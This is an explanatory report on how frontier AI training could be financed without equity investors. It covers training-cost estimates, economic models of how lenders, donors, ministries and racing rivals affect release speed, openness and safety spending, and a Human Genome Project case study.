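# Financing frontier AI training without equity investors

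## What a frontier training run costs and what equity investors provide

A frontier AI model is one at or near the most capable of its time, and a frontier training run is the computation that produces it. Thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) until it handles its training data well. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have paid for much of this expensive work by selling equity, or ownership shares, whose holders receive whatever remains once the company has met its other obligations. Charities, science ministries, public computing centres, banks, prize sponsors and groups of governments have also paid for large research projects, and some of them have paid for AI models. How far any of them could replace shareholders depends on how much training costs and what shareholders contribute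 besides cash. Changing funders might also affect how quickly a laboratory releases its models, how much it publishes and how much it spends on safety.

### Estimating the cost of one run

Nobody buys chips for a single run and throws them away afterwards, so the cost of a run depends on how much of the chips' value one charges to it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, most of them researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on the AI industry, worked out a method. They start with the purchase price of a chip and add its share of the server around it and of the networking between servers, which raises the price by about 23%. They then write this sum off at the pace at which better chips make old ones obsolete. By their figures, hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The charge for a run is roughly

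value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, treated as a straight line. Take 10,000 chips worth $40,000 each with their servers and networking, and run them for 90 days. The equipment is worth $400 million, and the run uses up about $32 million of it. Electricity comes on top: chip-hours times the power each chip draws, times an overhead for cooling, times the price of power.

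On this basis, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. Across 41 models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their data end in 2023, so the rate describes past growth, but they extrapolated it to project a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. As a check, they multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. This gave a similar growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but about twice the cost for individual models, so a training cost is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

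The upfront cost of hardware matters more to a funder than the headline numbers. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 took about $800 million, twenty times the amount that the run used up. Somebody had to provide that money in advance and bear the risk that the chips would stand idle afterwards or lose value faster than expected. The sums have since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

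Companies also use equity to pay staff. Cottier and colleagues included experiments and research staff in their cost estimates for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, hardware for 47–64%, and energy for only 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was shares in the company, and without them staff made up a third or less of the total. A charity or government laboratory has no shares to give, so it must make up the difference in cash or hire people who will work for less.

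The estimates omit data-centre buildings, the purchase of training data, and interest on any loan that paid for the chips.

### The final run and the research behind it

Before the final training run, a laboratory tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Spending on R&D compute covers all of this plus the final run, and is far larger than the cost of the final run alone. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two amounts for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the paper takes R&D compute spending from the documents they published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, and estimates the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models.

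| Company | Period of spending | R and D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of all the models it released from that year's work, including GPT-4.5, and about $4.5 billion on everything else. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without MiniMax's video models, the share spent on final runs falls to about 12%. None of the three sums includes salaries.

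These ratios fit poorly with the 2024 study, which assumed that developing a model, including experiments, took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. For OpenAI the multiple is about ten. The two calculations differ in scope, since Denain and Wu counted a company's whole research programme and the earlier study counted only the work leading to one model. A funder who wants a laboratory that can stay at the frontier should budget for the larger multiple. A funder who only wants to reproduce a known result might need less, because others have already paid for the failed experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

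### Where spending stands in late 2026

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, which made unusually good figures public. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch, November 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. The filing also gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16,956 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and its compute costs as 58% of revenue (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). That works out to $9.8 billion, which agrees with the Epoch figure.

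That sum pays for the computers that answer customers' requests as well as for research, of which a training run is only a part. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of the year went to serving customers. The third-quarter jump partly reflects higher prices as well as greater volume. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under long-term ones.

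Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so the current cost of a single frontier run has to be inferred. If two-thirds of Anthropic's third-quarter bill went on R&D, and final runs took between 10% and 23% of that, as at the three companies above, Anthropic spent between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion on final runs in three months. Both assumptions could be wrong, and a run need not fit within a quarter. Still, the largest runs of late 2026 probably cost around a billion dollars each at the prices developers pay, roughly in line with the 2024 projection, while keeping a laboratory at the frontier costs tens of billions a year.

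### What shareholders supply besides cash

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion to it in exchange for shares. The deal valued the company at $852 billion, including the new investment, so the new investors were to get about a seventh of it. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored the round, and individuals put in over $3 billion through banks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) put Amazon's part at $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, a condition that could give a company a reason to hurry.

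None of this money has a repayment date. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had expanded a credit line with a group of banks to about $4.7 billion, which it had not yet used. If it borrowed from the banks, it would owe them interest and principal however its models fared, whereas it owes its shareholders no scheduled payments.

Shareholders also absorb losses. Epoch AI, citing reporting by The Information, records that in December 2025 Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Few lenders would finance a company through such losses without collateral. By 2026 customers were covering most of the cost. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gave an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months.

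Equity has therefore shifted from paying current bills towards backing future ones. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If revenue disappoints, the owners' stake shrinks first, because suppliers and lenders hold fixed claims. That protection is partly why others are willing to sign long contracts or to lend, including the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI traced to Anthropic's computers.

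In return, shareholders get the residual claim, the right to whatever value remains after the fixed claims. If a company grows tenfold, its lenders get the agreed interest, while a shareholder's stake may grow tenfold too. In its announcement, OpenAI offered the public a share in the "upside economics" of the company and of AI in general. The prospect of a very large gain persuades people to accept a real chance of losing everything. It is also the usual reason to suspect that shareholders will press a laboratory to sell early, keep its methods secret and cut back on safety.

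Shareholders normally have votes as well as a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that gives investors much of the risk and gain but little control. Class A shares, which are offered to the public, carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have the same claim on profits but ordinarily no votes. A single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. Class T shares, which also carry no economic rights, let a trust with financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board.

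This complicates any comparison between funding sources, because two companies that both depend on equity may answer to quite different people. Even investors without votes have some power, because a laboratory that needs to raise money again has to care what they think.

Large technology companies can often train models without selling shares by using profits from their other businesses, as Google can with its advertising income. This is still shareholders' money, because profit belongs to the owners once the company has met its other obligations, and the directors could pay it out as dividends. When the directors spend it on chips, the owners give up the dividend and take the risk, just as if they had bought new shares, but managers do not have to persuade new investors first. These funds are also limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft,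 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

### The other ways to pay

The alternatives differ in who loses if the model fails.

- A gift is money that a donor hands over with no claim to repayment or profit, as donors did in OpenAI's early years as a charity.
- A grant is money that a government body or foundation awards for a particular piece of research, and that the recipient must spend on that work.
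- Public compute is time on computers that a public body has bought with public money and allocates to researchers or firms.
- A loan is money that the borrower must repay with interest on agreed dates, whether or not the model earns anything.
- A prize is a sum that a sponsor pays only to someone who has already reached a stated goal.
- A consortium is a group of governments, firms or institutions that pay for and govern one project together.

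If a training run is funded by a gift, a grant or public compute, the donor or the taxpayer bears the loss if it fails. With a loan, the borrower bears the loss until it runs out of money, and then the lender does. With a prize, every contestant who does not win bears their own loss. Loans and prizes therefore cannot replace equity on their own, because a government or a donor must still pay for the attempt or provide capital to absorb losses if shareholders do not. A consortium divides the risk among its members, who may each have raised their share of the money in any of these ways.

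### Three outcomes to compare

Release speed is how soon and how often a laboratory makes new models available. Release dates are public, so the interval between releases is easy to measure, though a short interval may reflect more computers rather than more haste. A better measure would be the time from the end of training to release, when the laboratory can test the finished model, but outsiders know this only if the laboratory publishes both dates. Models that a laboratory finished and then held back are even harder to count.

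Openness is the extent to which a laboratory publishes a model and the materials used to make it. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters. It is fully open if the laboratory also publishes the training data, code and methods. Openness is the easiest of the three outcomes to observe, because anyone can check what is available for download. More openness is not always better, because a laboratory cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

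Safety spending is the money, staff time and compute that go into testing models for dangerous abilities, making them behave as intended and guarding them against theft and misuse. Public accounts give little information about it. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, has categories for R&D compute, other compute, staff and the remainder, but none for safety. Outsiders can count only substitutes, such as the size of safety teams, the number of safety papers, or the compute that a company has promised to safety work. All of these depend on what the company classifies as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can record the cost as safety spending or as product development.

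## Economic models of shareholders, lenders, donors and governments

Outsiders see little of what a laboratory spends on safety, but they can often work out what its funders would gain or lose if it took more care. Economists have modelled such incentives since the 1970s, mostly for ordinary companies, hospitals and state factories. They start from the funder's claim (what the funder receives if a project succeeds and loses if it fails) and derive what the people in charge would choose. A single hypothetical laboratory is enough to illustrate these models.

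Suppose the laboratory has finished training a model. If it releases the model now, it has a 70% chance of ending up worth $30 billion and a 30% chance of something going badly wrong and leaving it worth nothing. Testing first raises the chance of success to 95%, but rivals gain ground in the meantime, so success is worth only $24 billion. The expected value is 0.7 × $30 billion = $21 billion for releasing now and 0.95 × $24 billion = $22.8 billion for testing first.

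### Owners, lenders and risk shifting

Owners with no debt keep the model's whole value, so they test it before release. Shareholders do not always prefer a quick release, because they lose everything if the laboratory collapses. Their choice depends on how much value they lose by waiting. They would release the model immediately if it were worth less than about 22.1 after testing, instead of 24.

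Now suppose the laboratory owes 15, due once the outcome is known. Limited liability, the rule that owners need not pay a company's debts out of their own pockets, means the lenders get nothing if the laboratory fails.

| Expected value, debt of 15 | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0.7 × (30 − 15) = 10.5 | 0.95 × (24 − 15) = 8.55 |
| Lenders | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 | 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 |
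| Both together | 21 | 22.8 |

The owners now prefer to release, but the lenders would rather they tested. If the owners release, they gain 1.95 and the lenders lose 3.75, so total value falls by 1.8. The owners repay only if the laboratory survives, so each unit of debt costs them 0.95 on average if they test and 0.7 if they don't. For any debt D below 24, testing is worth 0.95 × (24 − D) to the owners and releasing is worth 0.7 × (30 − D), so releasing is worth more to them once D exceeds 7.2.

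In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic derivation of risk shifting, the incentive for an indebted owner to take risks at lenders' expense. In their model, an owner-manager borrows and then chooses between two investments that cost the same, one with a wider spread of results. They treat the owner's shares as an option to buy the firm back from its lenders for the amount of the debt. The option gains value as the spread widens, because the owner keeps the good results and can walk away from the bad ones. The owner may therefore prefer the riskier investment even when it lowers the value of the whole firm. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker on borrowed money with only a small stake of one's own, and remark that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

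Lenders can anticipate this. Suppose the laboratory wants to borrow 10, and lenders want only to get that back on average. If they trusted the owners to test, they would ask for a repayment of about 10.5. But 10.5 is more than 7.2, so the owners would release without testing once they had the money. Lenders therefore ask for about 14.3 (10 ÷ 0.7). The owners then expect 11, compared with 12.8 if they could have committed to testing. The owners bear this loss of 1.8, which fits Jensen and Meckling's conclusion that lenders who anticipate the gamble charge for it in advance.

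The owners should then be willing to pay up to 1.8 for a promise that lenders believe. A loan contract can include covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep, and one could require testing before release. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants would be enough, because management makes decisions continuously and it is "almost impossible to completely specify such conditions" unless the lenders run the firm themselves. A clause requiring a laboratory to "test adequately" would be very hard to enforce. A clause naming an outside tester and a minimum testing period seems more practical, much as lenders already rely on independent auditors for a firm's accounts.

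Several of the assumptions fit frontier laboratories badly. In the example, the choice changes when debt reaches about a third of the laboratory's value, but OpenAI's unused credit line is under 1% of its valuation, so borrowing that much would hardly affect its decisions. Long contracts for computing might matter more, because a laboratory has to pay for them regardless of how its models perform. They burden it less than a loan of the same size, since it gets the use of computers in return, but if demand disappoints or chip prices fall, the amount by which the payments exceed the value of the computing works much like debt. Jensen and Meckling also consider a single decision, whereas a laboratory that expects to borrow again next year has a reputation to protect.

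These models also assume that whoever makes the decisions owns the shares. Without that assumption, a manager who owns a fraction of the shares bears only that fraction of the cost of anything the manager enjoys. The usual example is perquisites, but the same reasoning applies to extra safety work that never pays for itself. If a founder with 10% of the shares spends $2 million of the company's money on such work, the founder loses $0.2 million and the other shareholders lose $1.8 million. New investors who expect this spending will pay less for their shares, so the founder bears the cost when selling them. Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate such spending if rivals have similar costs. At Anthropic, where the founders' controlling votes come from a share with no claim on profits, managers could spend more on safety than shareholders would choose, or rush a release for prestige.

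### Debt overhang and the repayment date

Debt can also make owners unwilling to put more money in, a problem economists call debt overhang. Myers (1976) showed this in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year. Suppose the tests have gone well and everyone knows that the model would be worth 24 on the market, but bringing it there needs another 10 from the owners. Without debt, they would put in 10 to get 24. If they already owe 15, they would put in 10 and keep only 9, so they refuse. They invest only if the value exceeds the outlay plus the debt, here 25.

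Debt can also discourage spending on safety. Take the laboratory that owes 15 and releases at once, earning 30 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A repair that costs 1 and raises its chance of success from 70% to 75% adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 in expected value, so it is worth making. But half of that gain goes to the lenders, who are repaid more often. The owners would pay 1 to gain 0.75, so they don't make the repair.

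Both sides would gain if the lenders accepted less. In the finished-model example, if the lenders cut the debt from 15 to 13, the owners would invest and gain 1, and the lenders would receive 13 instead of nothing. Myers thought this possible but costly, because lenders need to know what the project is worth and the owners have an incentive to understate it. A covenant against paying dividends would help a little, since owners who cannot take money out of the firm have more reason to invest it in a good project.

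Myers concluded that firms should borrow less when much of their value lies in future investments rather than in assets they already own. By that reasoning, a laboratory should pay for computers and buildings with debt and for research on its next model with equity. The debt that Epoch AI traced to Anthropic's computers fits this reasoning, although chips lose value much faster than most buildings.

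Another of Myers's remedies is short-term borrowing. If the loan falls due before the owners decide whether to invest, it cannot distort that decision, and frequent renewal lets borrower and lender adjust their terms. He assumes perfect capital markets, in which a firm worth more than its debts can always find a new lender, but a laboratory in the middle of its tests might not find one.

Suppose the laboratory owes only 5. With a distant repayment date, its owners would test, because 0.95 × 19 = 18.05 is more than 0.7 × 25 = 17.5. Now suppose the loan falls due after an immediate release would have earned money but before a tested one could. Owners who test then have to refinance, and assume that they lose the laboratory if they cannot. If they find a new lender with probability r, testing is worth 18.05 × r to them. They release without testing once r drops below about 0.97, so even a sound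 borrower would skip testing if the chance of refusal were 4%. An expensive new loan can have the same effect if it adds more than about 0.6 to the repayment.

The existing lender should agree to wait, because waiting raises its chance of repayment from 70% to 95%. The owners hurry only if the lender cannot tell a careful laboratory from a failing one, or if there are many lenders and some refuse. Both seem likely with a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. A laboratory can protect itself by borrowing for longer or by keeping enough cash to cover the testing period, but it then pays interest on idle money.

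### Harm to outsiders

The example so far counts only the losses of owners and lenders. A model that helps criminals, or causes damage on its own, also hurts people who have no claim on the laboratory. Suppose rivals move faster, so that a tested model is worth 21 if it succeeds. Testing is then worth 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, and even owners without debt release at once. If a failure also does harm H to outsiders, the average harm is 0.3 × H from releasing now and 0.05 × H from testing first. When the harm to outsiders is included, testing is better once H exceeds 4.2, but the owners still release at once however large H is.

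Making the laboratory pay damages has a limited effect. In the example, the laboratory is worth nothing after a failure, so the victims cannot collect and the owners can disregard them. Compulsory insurance would work better if the insurer could check whether the laboratory had tested. The premium would be roughly 0.3 × H without tests and 0.05 × H with them, and the owners would have to pay it before they knew the outcome.

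Lenders protect outsiders only incidentally, when the event that harms outsiders also leaves the borrower unable to repay. If people misuse a model that keeps earning subscription revenue, the loan is safe and the lender has no reason to object. If repayment is due soon, the lender may even want the model released earlier.

### What a nonprofit's managers want instead of profit

A donor could choose to consider harm to outsiders, but the managers run the laboratory. The law bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the non-distribution constraint. He argued in 1980 that it reassures customers and donors who cannot judge what their money buys, because managers who cannot keep the surplus have less reason to cheat them.

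*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models this argument. An entrepreneur takes the customer's money before choosing the quality of the product, which no court can verify. Quality costs money, but the entrepreneur loses b, in conscience or reputation, for each unit by which quality falls. The owner of a company keeps what is left over as income. The head of a nonprofit can only spend it on perquisites, such as a better office or an easier job, and values each dollar spent this way at d, which is less than a dollar. The owner raises quality until one more unit costs b, while the head of the nonprofit raises it until one more unit costs b ÷ d. If d is one half and quality q costs q²/2, quality in the nonprofit is twice as high.

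The release decision works the same way. Suppose again that testing is worth 19.95 and releasing without testing is worth 21, and that managers mind a public failure as much as losing B. Owner-managers then test only if B exceeds 4.2, while managers of a nonprofit who value its surplus at half its cash worth test once B exceeds 2.1. The weaker profit motive means that less concern about failure is enough to make managers test, but managers with a B of zero release the model without testing in either kind of organisation.

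The result depends on perquisites being a poor substitute for cash. For an AI researcher, the perquisites include fame for building the most capable model and many chips for their own experiments, which some people might value as highly as money. If so, d is close to 1 and the nonprofit hurries as much as the company. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, is more hopeful, arguing that a mission takes the place of the profit motive. But if the mission is to build very capable AI before anyone less careful does, it may well favour speed.

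Glaeser (2002) found in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that weakly governed nonprofits tend to come to resemble workers' cooperatives. He saw clear signs that elite staff had taken over in hospitals, museums, universities and churches. These institutions still did their basic jobs reasonably well, which he attributed to competition for customers. In an AI laboratory, the elite staff would probably be the leading researchers, who might steer money towards interesting research and away from routine testing, while competition pushed the laboratory to release models early.

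Critics also doubt the basic argument. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, maintains that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and that comparing what each manager would gain from cheating is the wrong method. A manager's losses matter too. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that for-profit and nonprofit entrepreneurs bear the same non-cash cost of poor quality, but when customers discover it, a company's owner also loses some of the value of their shares, while the head of a charity has no shares to lose.

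Nonprofit status is a weak commitment when a lot of money is at stake. Glaeser and Shleifer show that entrepreneurs with very profitable firms are unlikely to choose it, because they could take the profits only as perquisites, which are worth less to them than cash. It also fails to bind them if they can convert to a for-profit company after taking the money. In the model, donations improve quality because managers who already have plenty of perquisites care less about getting more, but donations fall one for one as the organisation's other income rises. A nonprofit laboratory whose products sell should therefore expect donations, and its donors' influence, to shrink.

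Donors have a clearer effect on openness. Suppose publishing a model's weights would cut its value to the laboratory from 24 to 15, because customers could run it themselves, but would be worth 20 to everyone else. Shareholders would refuse to publish, while a donor who valued benefits to the public and to the laboratory equally would insist on it, unless the weights were dangerous in the wrong hands. Scientists who live on grants also have a reason to publish papers, which help them win the next grant, but a paper can leave out the weights, data and code.

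### Ministries and the soft budget constraint

Officials at a science ministry get some of the credit or blame for what a laboratory does, but no share of its earnings. If a success is worth 2 to an official and a public failure is worth −10, a tested release is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 and an immediate one is worth −1.6, so the official insists on tests. If a failure is worth −40, even a tested release is worth −0.1, and the official keeps the model in the laboratory. But if parliament wants to see results and will vote on the budget before the tests are over, the vote works like a repayment date, and the ministry may prefer a showy early demonstration.

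Public money has a further weakness, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai named the soft budget constraint. He had watched state-owned firms in socialist economies lose money year after year without closing, because the state always covered their deficits. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), by Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland, surveys the theory that grew from this observation. One explanation shows how a government can keep funding a bad project even without political favouritism. Suppose a ministry has spent 10 on a project that will be worth 12 when finished, and learns that finishing it will take another 8. The project should never have started, because its total cost of 18 exceeds its value. But the 10 is already spent, and spending another 8 yields 12, so the ministry pays. A laboratory that foresees this has little reason to give an honest first estimate.

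An expected rescue also makes early release more attractive. If a failed laboratory would receive new funds worth R to the people who run it, releasing now is worth 21 + 0.3 × R to them and testing first is worth 22.8 + 0.05 × R. They therefore release now if R exceeds 7.2, the same threshold as for debt, because in both cases somebody else absorbs part of the loss. This assumes they gain in full from success, as the owners of a company with a state guarantee would. Civil servants gain much less, so a soft budget is more likely to lead them to delay and overspend than to release early.

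Ministries can harden the budget constraint by setting a legal cap on spending, or by sharing the cost with partners who must all agree before anyone pays more. A private investor who has put billions into one laboratory faces the same choice as a government when the laboratory asks for more money.

### Racing against other laboratories

The cost of delay in these examples depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this competition. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another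 team builds a working AI. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that lowers s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it. But lowering s also slightly raises the chance of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ ÷ (e × n), or at full safety if that is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s.

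They also solved two cases with more information, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

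A funder can change some of these numbers. Paying for a new laboratory adds a team, which usually raises the danger, and persuading two laboratories to merge removes one. More teams can be safer, however, when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the danger is slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0% against 4.7%), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

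Enmity is probably the easiest factor to influence. An investor with shares in two rival laboratories gains whichever wins, and a consortium gives its members a common stake, though each may try to leave the others to pay. A prize for whoever comes first increases enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Technology largely determines μ, although they think funders could favour research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

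In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", the race is safest when no laboratory knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A donor who requires a laboratory to publish its test results might therefore make rivals less careful. But "Racing to the Precipice" also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build trust or agree on limits. If laboratories already know their own capabilities, making all of them public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity and μ are low.

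The model leaves out most of what a funder sees. It has one race with one winner, whereas real laboratories release a new AI model every few months and share the market. In the model, one team's success harms another only through enmity, e, while real rivals also take one another's customers, staff and investors. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. A laboratory with heavy debts, or with a government ready to rescue it, has less to lose, so it would choose a lower safety level, s, than their formulas give.

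## Statistical studies of funding sources: speed, openness and safety

The economic models predict what people would do under each kind of funding. Economists test such predictions by comparing the results of similar work that different funders paid for. But funders choose their projects, so if a foundation's scientists write better papers than a ministry's, the foundation may have helped them or may just have picked better scientists. The best studies use cases where something close to luck decided who got which funding. There are too few AI laboratories for that, so the evidence comes from studies of genes, energy start-ups, drug trials, factories, airlines and nursing homes.

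### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005. Its consortium of laboratories, eventually in six countries, got most of its money from governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

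In February 1996 the project's scientists met in Bermuda and agreed that each large centre would automatically post online any assembled stretch of sequence longer than 1,000 letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases at once. John Sulston and Robert Waterston proposed these rules, known as the Bermuda Principles. They had already shared data this way with other biologists while mapping the DNA of a small worm. Daily release let the centres check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same region twice, and supporters hoped it would also deter patents on raw sequence. Some colleagues objected that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines are working properly.

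Public money alone did not make the laboratories open. The German research ministry let its scientists keep new data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of drug companies three months' privileged access. In Japan, finished sequence could take six months to reach the public. In March 1997 the heads of the two American programmes warned the German ministry that a country with such a rule was not really part of the project, and by the next year's meeting the ministry had lifted the rule for its sequencing laboratories. The openness came largely from the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which were rich enough to sequence the whole genome without partners and made data release a condition of joining. Even so, some centres were releasing data only once a quarter in 1997.

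In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years and at much lower cost. Celera belonged to Perkin-Elmer, so shareholders carried the risk. It planned to break all the DNA into random fragments, read them and use computers to reassemble them, without the slow work of mapping the genome first. It would earn money from database subscriptions and from patents on selected genes. Venter offered to release data every three months. Kabata and Thaldar (2023), in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, record the reply to critics who wanted daily release: a company need not publish at all, and "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera never made the quarterly releases.

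The targets moved quickly after that.

| Date | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1998 | Full sequence by 2005 | – |
| May 1998 | – | Full sequence within three years |
| Autumn 1998 | Working draft by end of 2001, full sequence by end of 2003 | – |
| March 1999 | Working draft by spring 2000 | Full sequence by end of 2001 |
| What happened | Draft published February 2001, project declared complete April 2003 | Draft published February 2001, sequencing stopped |

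Collins, Patrinos and colleagues (1998) set the autumn 1998 targets in *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. The March 1999 dates come from *HUMAN GENOME*, California Healthline's summary of Financial Times reporting.

Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, admitted to Goodman in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that Celera's plan had a "crystallizing effect", but said the public laboratories would keep to the faster timetable even if Celera gave up the next day. Richard Gibbs, who ran one of the American sequencing centres, pointed out that the project was already two years ahead of schedule, which may well explain why the target moved from 2005 to 2003. Celera's influence is easier to see in the working draft, which was new in the 1998 plan and was brought forward by 18 months the following March. The Wellcome Trust also increased its contribution, and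 in 1999 the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centres.

The draft had more gaps than the planned final version, and some of the project's advisers worried that people might accept it as the finished product. The project's funders later paid for the finished sequence, while Celera stopped at the draft.

The public project also sped up Celera, because anyone could download its data. In *On the sequencing of the human genome*, Waterston, Lander and Sulston pointed out that Celera's 2001 paper contained no assembly made from its own data alone. Celera had read each letter about five times on average, then cut the public project's assembled sequence into evenly overlapping pieces and combined them with its own data. To test how much information such pieces carry, Waterston and colleagues cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 and had a computer program rebuild it. The program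 recovered half of the chromosome in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters when it used evenly spaced pieces that covered every letter twice. The corresponding length was 11,000 letters when it used random pieces with five-fold coverage. The three were leaders of the public project and hardly neutral, and they did not argue that Celera's method could never work. But they showed that private money alone did not produce Celera's draft.

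The public project nearly lost its funding because of the competition. At a hearing in June 1998, members of the US Congress asked whether the government was now paying for something that a company would do anyway. Collins answered that the project was releasing its data daily, while Celera's owners could change their minds about releasing anything. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that this is how daily release, which had begun as a contested tool for coordination, became the project's main public justification.

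### What Celera's restrictions cost

From 2001 to 2003, Celera held data on about 6% of human genes, which the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. But nobody could redistribute them, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access to the database, even though everyone knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

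Williams's 2010 working paper *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, which became a journal article in 2013, used this episode to measure how restrictions affect later work. Williams compared Celera's 1,682 genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

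Part of this gap arose because Celera's genes were less promising on average, as the public project had first targeted genes that doctors already cared about. After adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams found a gap of about 0.33 papers per gene, down from 0.88. The gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points, which is still almost a quarter of the average rate.

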